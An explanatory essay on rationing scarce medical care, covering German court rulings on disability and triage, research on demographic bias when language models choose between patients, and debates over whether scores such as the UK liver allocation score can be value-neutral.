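When the pandemic began, Germany had no law on rationing intensive care. Hospitals relied on recommendations from medical associations, which based priority mainly on the prospect of successful treatment. Nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had left them unprotected. Most of them had physical impairments and depended on assistance. They feared that doctors would read their impairments as additional illnesses or signs of frailty, and therefore as evidence of poor prospects.

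In July 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to issue an urgent order because it saw no specific risk at that time that intensive care would run out. It decided the case on 16 December 2021. The court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) states that the constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability and also requires the state to protect disabled people from such treatment by others. The court found that parliament had violated this duty by doing nothing. It upheld eight of the nine complaints and told parliament to act as soon as possible, but left it broad freedom to choose how.

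The court accepted the prospect of surviving the acute illness as a constitutionally permissible criterion. But it saw a danger in how doctors might estimate that prospect, for instance by assuming that a disability always comes with other illnesses or a poor recovery. The order covered only discrimination because of disability. The lawyer Hans-Georg Dederer argued in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* (Dederer, 2021) that protection against this would make sense only as part of a general law on triage.

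Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect in December 2022. It applied when an infectious disease contributed to the shortage, and it made the patient's current and short-term probability of survival the only criterion. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a legal summary, lists its other provisions. Doctors could not consider disability, age or degree of frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience of intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Nobody could take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, which is called ex-post triage in Germany.

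Excluding age is hard to reconcile with the criterion. Hermsen and colleagues' patients over 80 died at six times the rate of those under 40, so a doctor who estimates short-term survival without considering age leaves out one of the best predictors. On a generous reading of the exclusion, she could still consider a weak heart or damaged lungs, which often come with age. But she could hardly have used a formula that adds points for each year of age, even if using it would have saved more lives.

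Doctors, supported by their union, challenged section 5c because it restricted how they treat patients. The Constitutional Court declared the section void on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. The court agreed that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession. Such interference needs a valid law, and the court held that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one because the constitution leaves the matter to the sixteen states. Two of the eight judges dissented.

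The court therefore never ruled on the content of section 5c, including whether short-term survival is the right criterion and whether the ban on ex-post triage goes too far. The duty to protect disabled people, set out in the 2021 order, also remains, although the law meant to fulfil it is void from the beginning. The medical association of the state of Bremen welcomed the decision in a statement titled *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatment is highly valued"; Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025).

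The states have been slow to fill the gap. In December 2025 they were still discussing whether and how to act together, according to *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025), a question in Berlin's state parliament with the government's reply. Berlin wanted identical rules in all sixteen states but gave no timetable. In April 2026 the German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, was still calling on the states to adopt uniform rules (Deutscher Behindertenrat, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*).

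### Is short-term survival the least discriminatory criterion?

The case for short-term survival is that it requires little judgment about the person. A doctor has to estimate only whether the patient will survive this illness with treatment, not how many years he has left, how good they will be or what he contributes to society. Many disabled people would do better under this criterion than under one that counts years. The man in the Massachusetts example, with a SOFA score of 7 and a fatal disease, would go ahead of the woman with a score of 16.

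The criterion also serves a purpose that all patients share. A ventilator given to someone who will die anyway helps nobody. In the Boston simulation, a lottery that ignored chances of survival led to more deaths overall, although no racial group consistently did better or worse under it. The Deutscher Behindertenrat itself accepts current and short-term survival as the only permissible criterion. It would count an additional illness only if it directly affects the patient's chance of surviving intensive care.

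But the position paper rejects the next step in American plans, which is to compare patients' chances. In its view, doctors should use the criterion only to determine whether a patient has a real prospect of surviving, not to rank the patients who do. It does not propose a method for choosing among them, but a lottery or order of arrival would be consistent with its view.

For example, two patients need the last ventilator, and each will die without it. By accurate estimates, one has an 80% chance of surviving with it, and the other, who has a muscle disease that weakens her breathing, has a 60% chance.

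| Rule | First patient's chance of survival | Second patient's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare their chances | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Draw lots | 40% | 30% | 0.70 |

If doctors compare chances of survival, they will always choose someone without the muscle disease over the woman who has it. This happens even when they judge her chances accurately and value her life equally, so a better score would not help her. If they draw lots, she has a 30% chance of living, but about ten more people die over 100 such cases. A society that takes the ban on disadvantaging disabled people seriously might accept those extra deaths when the chances of survival with treatment are 80% and 60%. It would be much harder to accept the deaths that would result if the chances were 80% and 5%. A test based only on whether a patient has a real prospect of survival therefore has to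 set a threshold somewhere between 5% and 60%.

The council's position is stronger because no doctor knows that one patient's chance is 80% and another's 60%. Where a score predicts little better than a coin toss, as SOFA did in Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals, ranking patients by it saves few lives and still puts the same kinds of people last. Where a score predicts well, as the combined score did in Boston, ignoring it loses more lives. The most defensible rule is probably to compare patients only when the difference in their chances is large and well supported, and to draw lots otherwise. Priority bands are meant to do this, but they put scores of 0 and 5 in the same band and scores of 5 and 6 in different ones.

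The ban on ex-post triage involves a similar trade-off, because it protects patients from repeated comparison but gives a great deal of weight to who falls ill first. Without the ban, a patient who is recovering slowly could lose her ventilator whenever somebody with better prospects arrived. In Boston, Black patients spent a median of 15 days on a ventilator and White patients 8, so a rule that took machines from slow recoverers might have affected Black patients more. With the ban, someone who fell ill on Monday and has a 10% chance of survival keeps the machine, and someone who arrives on Tuesday with an 80% chance dies.

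The council also wants hospitals to catch false assumptions about disability by writing down the reasons for each decision, involving nurses and doctors who are not treating the patient, and appointing advocates for disabled patients. An advocate could point out that the man who cannot speak is fully alert, which would remove his 2 extra points. An advocate could do much less for the woman with the muscle disease, because her 60% estimate is correct.

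## What language models do when asked to choose between people

START and the hospital rationing plans list the facts that count, but a general-purpose language model has no such list unless someone gives it one. Anything in a patient's record, including age, address or criminal convictions, can change its answer. Several research groups have tested which facts affect the answer by having models choose between people or recommend treatment for patients who differ only in a label.

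### One kidney, two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine language models choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared their choices with those of people who had faced the same cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the simplest experiment, the patients could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one of these, and each model was given every pair 60 times.

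Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients over older ones and lighter drinkers over heavier ones. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the one with more, as most people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. A hospital that replaced one of these models with another could unintentionally change which patient gets a kidney.

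The models also weighed facts more rigidly than people did. In a second experiment, 289 people and the models chose between patients who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People usually treated age as more important than drinking, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had cancer in remission. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

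In a set of cases that had divided people, the models often did not let a patient's children or drinking habits outweigh the number of serious crimes he had committed, even where people were willing to. The models also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how many hours the patient would work afterwards. People gave more weight than the models did to obesity and time spent waiting.

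Dickerson and colleagues treat the models' departures from human judgment as the problem. A defender of premise 2 would object just as much to a model that matched the human majority perfectly, because the majority also ranks people by who they are. But the cases contained little except personal characteristics, so a model that had to choose a patient could hardly avoid using them.

### How researchers estimate an exchange rate between lives

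*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses forced choices to estimate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Each question describes two states of the world and asks which the model would prefer, and the model must answer "A" or "B". The researchers put the options in both orders and repeat the questions, because the order can affect a model's answer.

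They then assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. The utility varies around an average μ with variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. For each country, the researchers next fit a curve

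U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities of different numbers of lives N. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in the other. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

A fairly mild bias can produce a ratio as large as ten to one. Suppose a model chooses one life in country B over one life in country A 79% of the time. If each variance is 0.5, this corresponds to a utility gap of 0.8. The number of lives in A needed to close that gap depends on a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives.

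| Value of a in both countries | Lives in A that equal one life in B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 55 |

The model favours B equally in all three rows. A large exchange rate may therefore mean either that the model strongly favours one nationality, or that it slightly favours one and hardly responds to how many people live. Insensitivity to numbers would be a serious fault in triage software, but a different one from prejudice.

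### Does the question create the ranking?

Critics object that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" cannot say that the lives are equal, so the method produces a ranking whether or not the model would otherwise give one. Surveys of people face the same objection. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the objection on GPT-4o with the 11 countries from the original analysis. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

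This is strong evidence that GPT-4o does not rank nationalities when it has an alternative. It doesn't show that the forced answers are meaningless, since a model with no leaning would have produced roughly equal scores on the four-point scale too. If two patients need one ventilator, someone still has to be chosen, and "no preference" does not determine who. If a program then required the model to name one of them, the ranking could return. It would be safer to accept "no preference" and draw lots.

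In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), models set different compensation for a one-hour delay depending on the country. Local wages and living costs could partly justify these differences, but wages are a much worse reason for saving one person instead of another.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility measurements on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. They let the models reason briefly before answering, and asked each question either on its own or as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The 50 outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, and a nuclear war.

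The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed from task to task, but the exchange rates varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The amount of money equivalent to a human life nearly doubled from one task to another, and rankings that involved human life were among the least stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculate rates as ratios of utilities, not as numbers of lives, so their figures can't be compared with the ten-to-one ratio for GPT-4o.

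A published exchange rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do in a hospital. None of the tasks was medical, so a hospital would have to test the model in its own software, with the wording its staff would use.

Longer reasoning may make models' verdicts more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten moral scenarios in three versions each, which differed in details such as the person's race, religion or criminal history. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three scenarios with reasoning off and one with it on, while GPT-5.5 went from two to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were inconsistent in one scenario either way. These improvements amount to one or two scenarios per model, and Madur's measure does not show which group received the harsher verdict. Companies have also released several generations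 of models since.

### The same patient with a different label

In practice, a model is more likely to assess patients one at a time than to choose between two of them. Omar, Soffer and colleagues studied whether a patient's social background changes such assessments in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the results published in 2025, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details but different descriptions of the patient, producing more than 1.7 million answers.

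The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the description said the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified the differences.

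The labels did more than push some groups to the back of the queue. A homeless man whom a model marks as urgent may be seen sooner, but he may also have an invasive procedure he doesn't need. If a label moves one person into the urgent category when there aren't enough beds, somebody with the same injuries and a different label waits longer, even though the model never compared the two.

Describing people differently can change the rule a model uses to make a decision. *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* reports an experiment in which models answered ethical dilemmas and researchers recorded which principle each answer put first. The models prioritized utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total benefit, in 6.7% of answers when the description was "Black transgender woman" and in 17.0% when it was "billionaires". A machine that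 saved the most lives among billionaires but drew lots among everyone else would not be impartial, even though either rule would be impartial if it applied to everyone.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the model's prompt. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, described a patient with repeated seizures to six leading models of late 2025. In one version the patient was a male banker from Texas, and in the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The medical facts were identical, and the correct diagnosis was epilepsy. The researchers then added an instruction to think about the diagnosis with all irrelevant facts removed. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for three of the models and for all six combined.

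| Model | Banker, no instruction | Woman, no instruction | Banker, with instruction | Woman, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All six models | 58 | 13 | 68 | 42 |

The instruction reduced the overall gap from 45 percentage points to 27, and in a second case, about treatment, from 25 to 8. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made the diagnostic gap worse. With only two cases and ten answers per version, the exact percentages mean little, and because the patients differed in sex, origin and wealth together, nobody can tell which detail mattered. But the instruction worked perfectly on one model and backfired on another, so a hospital can't rely on it without testing. Equal results are not enough either, since Claude Opus 4.5 had no diagnostic gap without the instruction because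 it never diagnosed epilepsy in either patient.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test. They asked whether a model told to ignore a person's race and gender answers as it would if it had never received them. Researchers can check this directly with a language model by deleting the details and asking again. The two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, made 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion.

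The table shows the average distance between each model's answers with the details and its answers without them. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A shift of 3.85 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%, though it might not change an answer that was already nearly certain.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
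| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions also partly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, so they would have looked like an improvement to anyone comparing only group averages. Putting a redacted version of the case into the same conversation removed the measurable differences between groups, but the answers were still about two to three times as far from the blind ones as they had been with no instruction.

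These decisions were about loans and jobs, and both models are old by late 2026 standards. Still, a model that is given a patient's race and told to ignore it is not person-blind, and the instruction may not even bring its answers closer to those of a person-blind model.

### Removing the details

Christian and Mazor had more success when they let each model send a redacted case to a fresh copy of itself, which had never received the original and so could not respond to the missing details. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in only 30%. GPT-4.1 always removed explicit mentions of race and gender, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests. A hospital would do better to remove these details with separate software before any model receives the record.

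Models can sometimes infer a personal characteristic from text even after explicit mentions of it are removed. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and Cato (2022) removed explicit indicators of race from clinical notes. Models could still identify patients' self-reported race, although human experts could not. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing biases in treatment.

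A model can infer a patient's race from a redacted note by combining weak clues, such as a neighbourhood, a chronic illness or a phrase that doctors use more often about some patients. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients belong to a certain group, and one such clue appears in 30% of their notes and 10% of everyone else's. A note with that clue has a 43% chance of belonging to a member of the group. The chance rises to 69% with two independent clues of the same strength, and to 87% with three. No single clue reveals much, so someone checking the redacted note may find nothing wrong with it. If past doctors treated patients with these clues differently, a model trained on their decisions can learn to do the same without working out the patient's race as a separate step.

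Removing every clue would damage the record, since doctors need some of them, such as chronic kidney disease or a child's age, to interpret the measurements. It is probably best to remove names, race, income, occupation and address routinely, and to keep age, sex or disability only where someone can explain how it changes what a measurement means.

### Letting the model abstain

When there is no good reason to prefer either patient, a model could decline to choose or ask for a coin toss. Dickerson and colleagues added a coin toss as an option in the kidney choices. People used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Offering options such as "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information" made little difference.

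Training helped only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. When a coin toss was among the options, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66% of the decisions correctly, up from 45% before training. The trained models did choose the coin toss, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a choice instead. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had tossed a coin.

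A language model asked to choose at random between two people may favour one of them, and nobody could tell from a single answer. A hospital that wants a lottery should therefore decide in advance which cases call for one and use an ordinary random-number generator for the draw.

### Letting the model measure and a fixed rule decide

A language model can also be used only to record a patient's condition, while a separate program assigns the triage category. Suppose a paramedic dictates that a homeless man of about 45 cannot walk, is breathing 34 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes her hand when asked. The model turns this into four entries, and the program, which never receives the word "homeless", applies START to them and marks him red. If the paramedic had described a government minister with the same readings, the entries and the category should be the same. An inspector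 can check this by swapping the descriptions and comparing the entries.

The kidney experiments suggest that a simple program could replace a language model in making the choice with little loss. One such program is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients' attributes. When the only options were the two patients, the tree predicted 77.6% of people's decisions, compared with 76.7% for Qwen-3-14B after training. The tree used age and dependents, so it was not person-blind, but anyone can read its questions and delete the ones about personal characteristics, which is impossible with a language model.

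This arrangement depends on accurate entries. A model only has to copy a breathing rate from the record, so a mistake is easy to spot. But the Massachusetts rationing plan asked whether an underlying condition would probably kill the patient within a year. A model filling in that entry would be making a prediction, which the patient's income or race could influence just as labels influenced the recommendations that Omar and colleagues studied. The rule would then apply any resulting bias consistently. Designers should limit the model to facts that someone has measured or observed, and have it leave an entry blank when the record doesn't contain the answer.

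## Whether any measure can be neutral about values

A program that applies START to a paramedic's readings is easy to inspect, but the people who wrote START had already decided what triage should achieve. The main objection to the proposal starts from decisions like theirs:

1. A measurement can guide action only once somebody has added a goal, a time horizon, a threshold and a way of adding up.
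2. People can set each of these differently while agreeing on every measurement.
3. Different settings save different people.
4. Measuring more accurately doesn't show which setting is right.

Therefore anyone who uses a measure to allocate care has made a choice of values, even if nobody discussed it.

A critic who argues this way can accept premise 3, that one can measure some quantities without ranking people, but objects to premise 4, that those quantities are enough to make the decision.

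### Three patients and one ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients, and its doctors know each patient's chances exactly.

| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Chance without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Y | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Z | 50% | 5% | 45 points |

X gets the ventilator if it goes to whoever is most likely to survive on it, Y if it goes to whoever gains most, and Z if it goes to whoever is in the greatest danger. All three rules use the same six probabilities, and none uses age, sex or occupation.

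The expected number of survivors among the three is 1.05 if X gets the ventilator, 1.25 if Y does and 1.20 if Z does. Few people would defend giving it to X, who will probably live anyway, when that means 20 more deaths per 100 such shortages than giving it to Y. Yet the American rationing plans came close to this rule when they favoured the patients most likely to survive. Their approach saves the most lives if everyone who goes without a ventilator dies, because a patient's chance of survival with treatment then equals the gain from treatment. When some patients would recover anyway, it can fail to save the most lives. The choice between Y and Z is harder. Helping Z means about five more deaths per 100 shortages, which someone who thinks the person in the greatest danger has the first claim might accept.

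People who agree on the goal of "benefit" can still calculate it in several ways. Y has the largest difference between the chances of survival with and without the ventilator. Z has the largest ratio, since the ventilator multiplies Z's chance of survival by ten, Y's by six and X's by one and a half. X has the largest relative fall in the risk of death, which medical trials often report. X's risk falls from 40% to 10%, or by three-quarters, compared with falls of 56% for Y and 47% for Z. A defender can rightly reply that only the difference tracks how many people live. A hospital that wants to save the most lives would be making a mistake if it used either of the other measures, so critics go too far if they treat every setting as a matter of opinion.

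The time horizon is harder to settle. Suppose the table gives each person's chance of leaving hospital alive, and Y also has badly scarred lungs. Y's chance of surviving a full year might be 45% with a ventilator and 5% without one, a gain of 40 points, while the others' chances stay the same. Z would then gain the most. A threshold can also change the result. If the hospital refused ventilators to anyone whose chance of surviving on one, as given in the table, was below 55%, Z would be excluded, and Y would be chosen under a rule that helps the person in the greatest danger.

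The crash example involved the same kinds of choice, since impact speed, the highest individual risk and expected deaths didn't all favour the same path. These choices also arise outside medicine and traffic. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines two ways public agencies combine criteria, adding up weighted points or applying the criteria in a fixed order. It finds that under both methods, deliberate decisions about whom to prioritise can directly cause unequal results between groups and within them.

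### Inductive risk

So far the chances themselves have not been in dispute, but philosophers of science have long debated whether values affect the evidence too. Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. By this reasoning, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

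The same reasoning applies to any alarm that turns a probability into an action. Suppose a monitor estimates the probability p that a patient will die unless staff move her to intensive care. Let L be the harm of leaving a dying patient where she is, and C the harm of moving someone who didn't need it. Moving her is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C / (C + L)

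If leaving a dying patient in place is nine times as bad as moving a patient unnecessarily, staff should move a patient whenever the probability that the patient is dying is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Hospital records can supply the probability, but not how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and let somebody else decide what to do. Defenders of premise 3 need a reply like this, because it limits value judgments to the choice of threshold and keeps them out of the measurement. Heather Douglas weakened Jeffrey's reply in 2000 by pointing to choices that scientists make earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, experts looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which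 showed tumours. Whoever classifies the borderline slides has to risk either a false alarm or a missed danger before anyone can report a probability. Researchers make a similar choice when they count a missing blood test as normal in calculating a SOFA score.

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be free of values seems to have lost ground among philosophers since 2000. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the argument to machine learning with the example of a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out. Governments might pass up better policies if researchers wrongly concluded from the scores that lives are hard to predict, or misdirect public money if researchers wrongly concluded the opposite.

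A threshold can also affect the measurements it is applied to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that tying a major decision to a risk threshold gives people a reason to produce low estimates. A doctor who knows that her patient will get a ventilator with a SOFA score of 5 but not 6 has a similar reason to record the lower score.

Still, values influence some measurements far more than others. A careful count of someone's breaths leaves very little room for them, but predicting five-year survival requires many decisions about which records to use and how to handle gaps in them. Inductive risk therefore weakens premise 3 only a little for simple readings, and more for the scores that hospitals build from those readings.

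### When cost stands in for need

Some of the most damaging choices concern what a number should represent. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply construct validity, an idea from the social sciences, to computer systems. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's quality or a patient's need for care, and a measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, validity concerns systematic errors, while reliability concerns random ones. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

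*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known failure of this kind. American hospitals and insurers used software to find patients who needed extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software scored patients by the predicted cost of their care and did not use race as an input. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal priority.

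An audit that compared predicted cost with actual cost would have found little wrong, because the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises Jacobs and Wallach's seven components of construct validity. Applying these components to cost as a measure of need shows where such an audit falls short.

| Component | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
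|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, sick people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover what matters? | No, untreated illness costs nothing |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures? | Not across races, since Black patients had more illness at the same score |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Access to care |
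| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | It predicts spending better than illness |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know? | Poorly, since people with little access to care are often sicker but can cost less |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Equally sick Black patients get less help |

The software's developers chose a poor measure of something most people agree on, so it would be a stretch to say that the software contained a rival theory of fairness. Hardly anyone believes that extra nursing should go to whoever runs up the largest bills, although an insurer might want it to go there to save money. Cost is also not a physical quantity, so defenders of physical proxies never proposed using it. Creatinine is a physical quantity, however, and the SOFA scores of Black patients showed that it can make a number meant to describe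 a patient's present condition also reflect their history.

Replacing cost still required choosing what to predict instead. Obermeyer and colleagues trained versions of the software to predict total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-scoring group in the first version, 21% in the second and 27% in the third. The number of conditions clearly reflects need better than dollars do, but it treats mild asthma and heart failure alike unless somebody decides how much worse heart failure is.

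### The British liver score

The developers of the United Kingdom's liver score had an explicit goal and used medical data, so their work is a fairer test of the proposal. In November 2013, a working unit began comparing ways of offering livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, the unit had to find the system that led to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared allocation by need, utility and benefit, which roughly correspond to the rules that choose Z, X and Y. The benefit model reduced deaths on the list and gained the most years of life.

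The scheme started in March 2018 for livers from donors who had died of brain death. For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient on the national list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the inputs include 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient's age is one of them, so the score is not person-blind.

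NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated survival over five years after a transplant, minus their estimated survival on the waiting list. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the limit was five years because longer follow-up data was hard to obtain. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that this limit would make the score underestimate how much younger people stood to gain.

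Suppose a 30-year-old man would live 3 more years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 60-year-old man would live 1 more year without one and 15 with one.

| Time horizon | Gain for the man of 30 | Gain for the man of 60 | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 4 years | The man of 60 |
| 10 years | 7 years | 9 years | The man of 60 |
| 20 years | 17 years | 14 years | The man of 30 |
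| Lifetime | 37 years | 14 years | The man of 30 |

The younger man comes first only if the horizon is longer than 17 years, so doubling it from 5 to 10 would not help him. The data for a 20-year horizon would have to come from people who had transplants at least 20 years ago, when treatment was different.

The real score has the same tendency. For patients assessed at a transplant unit in Edinburgh, it predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, the predictions were 1,599 and 1,573 days, which are close because the score caps predicted survival at five years. The older group's median score was nearly double the younger group's, although the two groups had equally severe liver disease.

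Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a liver transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver hardly varies. The score, which its designers presented as a measure of benefit, therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and is much closer to a measure of urgency. Likewise, if X, Y and Z all had the same chance of survival on the ventilator, choosing the patient with the largest gain would always mean choosing the one most likely to die without it.

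Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer for a liver transplant than those over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which draws on a BBC investigation. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* put the gap after the scheme began at 156 days. Narayanan and colleagues recount the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. She learned of the score by accident. There was no appeals process, and her doctors could not override the score.

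The score also contained an error that nobody would defend under any theory of fairness. All else being equal, it predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it. The developers had used separate formulas for the two groups, based on different records. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, apart from a break during the pandemic, until a revision in 2022.

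There is no sign that anybody chose the five-year limit to favour older patients. The limit conflicts with one of the scheme's own aims, since NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life as an expected result. To that extent the limit is a failure of validity, like using cost to measure need. But correcting it wouldn't make the score neutral. A lifetime horizon would usually put younger patients first, and somebody who thinks two people in equal danger have an equal claim would object to that too.

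### Numbers as a defence against distrust

To explain why institutions adopt such scores, the historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgment. US Army engineers, for example, developed detailed cost-benefit methods when other agencies and powerful opponents challenged their water projects. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

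Transplant committees are under similar pressure. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that no committee would want to decide how much to penalise a patient for past drinking, since any answer would provoke fierce objections. A score based on survival data lets committee members agree without that argument. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that automation favours utilitarian goals because these are easier to calculate than goals such as giving patients what they deserve.

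That conclusion is only partly right. A computer can draw lots, and it can rank patients by danger as easily as by benefit. Britain's earlier system ranked them by danger, using a few blood tests. What a patient deserves is hard to calculate, but a defender of person-blind rules would be glad to leave it out. Porter's account also partly supports the proposal, because distrust of officials is sometimes justified, and a patient with no connections has good reason to prefer a published formula to a surgeon's private judgment.

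### Is it enough to choose in advance and in public?

Defenders can admit that every measure needs a goal and still argue that choosing the goal is an acceptable kind of value choice. A doctor choosing between patients at the bedside knows who will die, and might be swayed by a patient's charm or a relative's persistence. A public body that decides years earlier whether to prioritise survival, gain or urgency cannot favour a friend. It also has time to hear objections, and everyone can find out what it decided.

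The liver scheme only partly met these conditions. Its designers worked in advance and invited comments, but they kept the five-year limit after a patient group identified the problem. They didn't know which individuals would lose, but they could have worked out which age group would. Choosing before anyone is identified protects against favouritism but does much less for people who already know which group they are in. The southern islanders in Taurek's example have the same complaint about the rescue ship.

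Public choice makes it easier to change course. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority when suitable adult hearts become available. Until then, children had come behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families had objected that children waited five times as long as adults.

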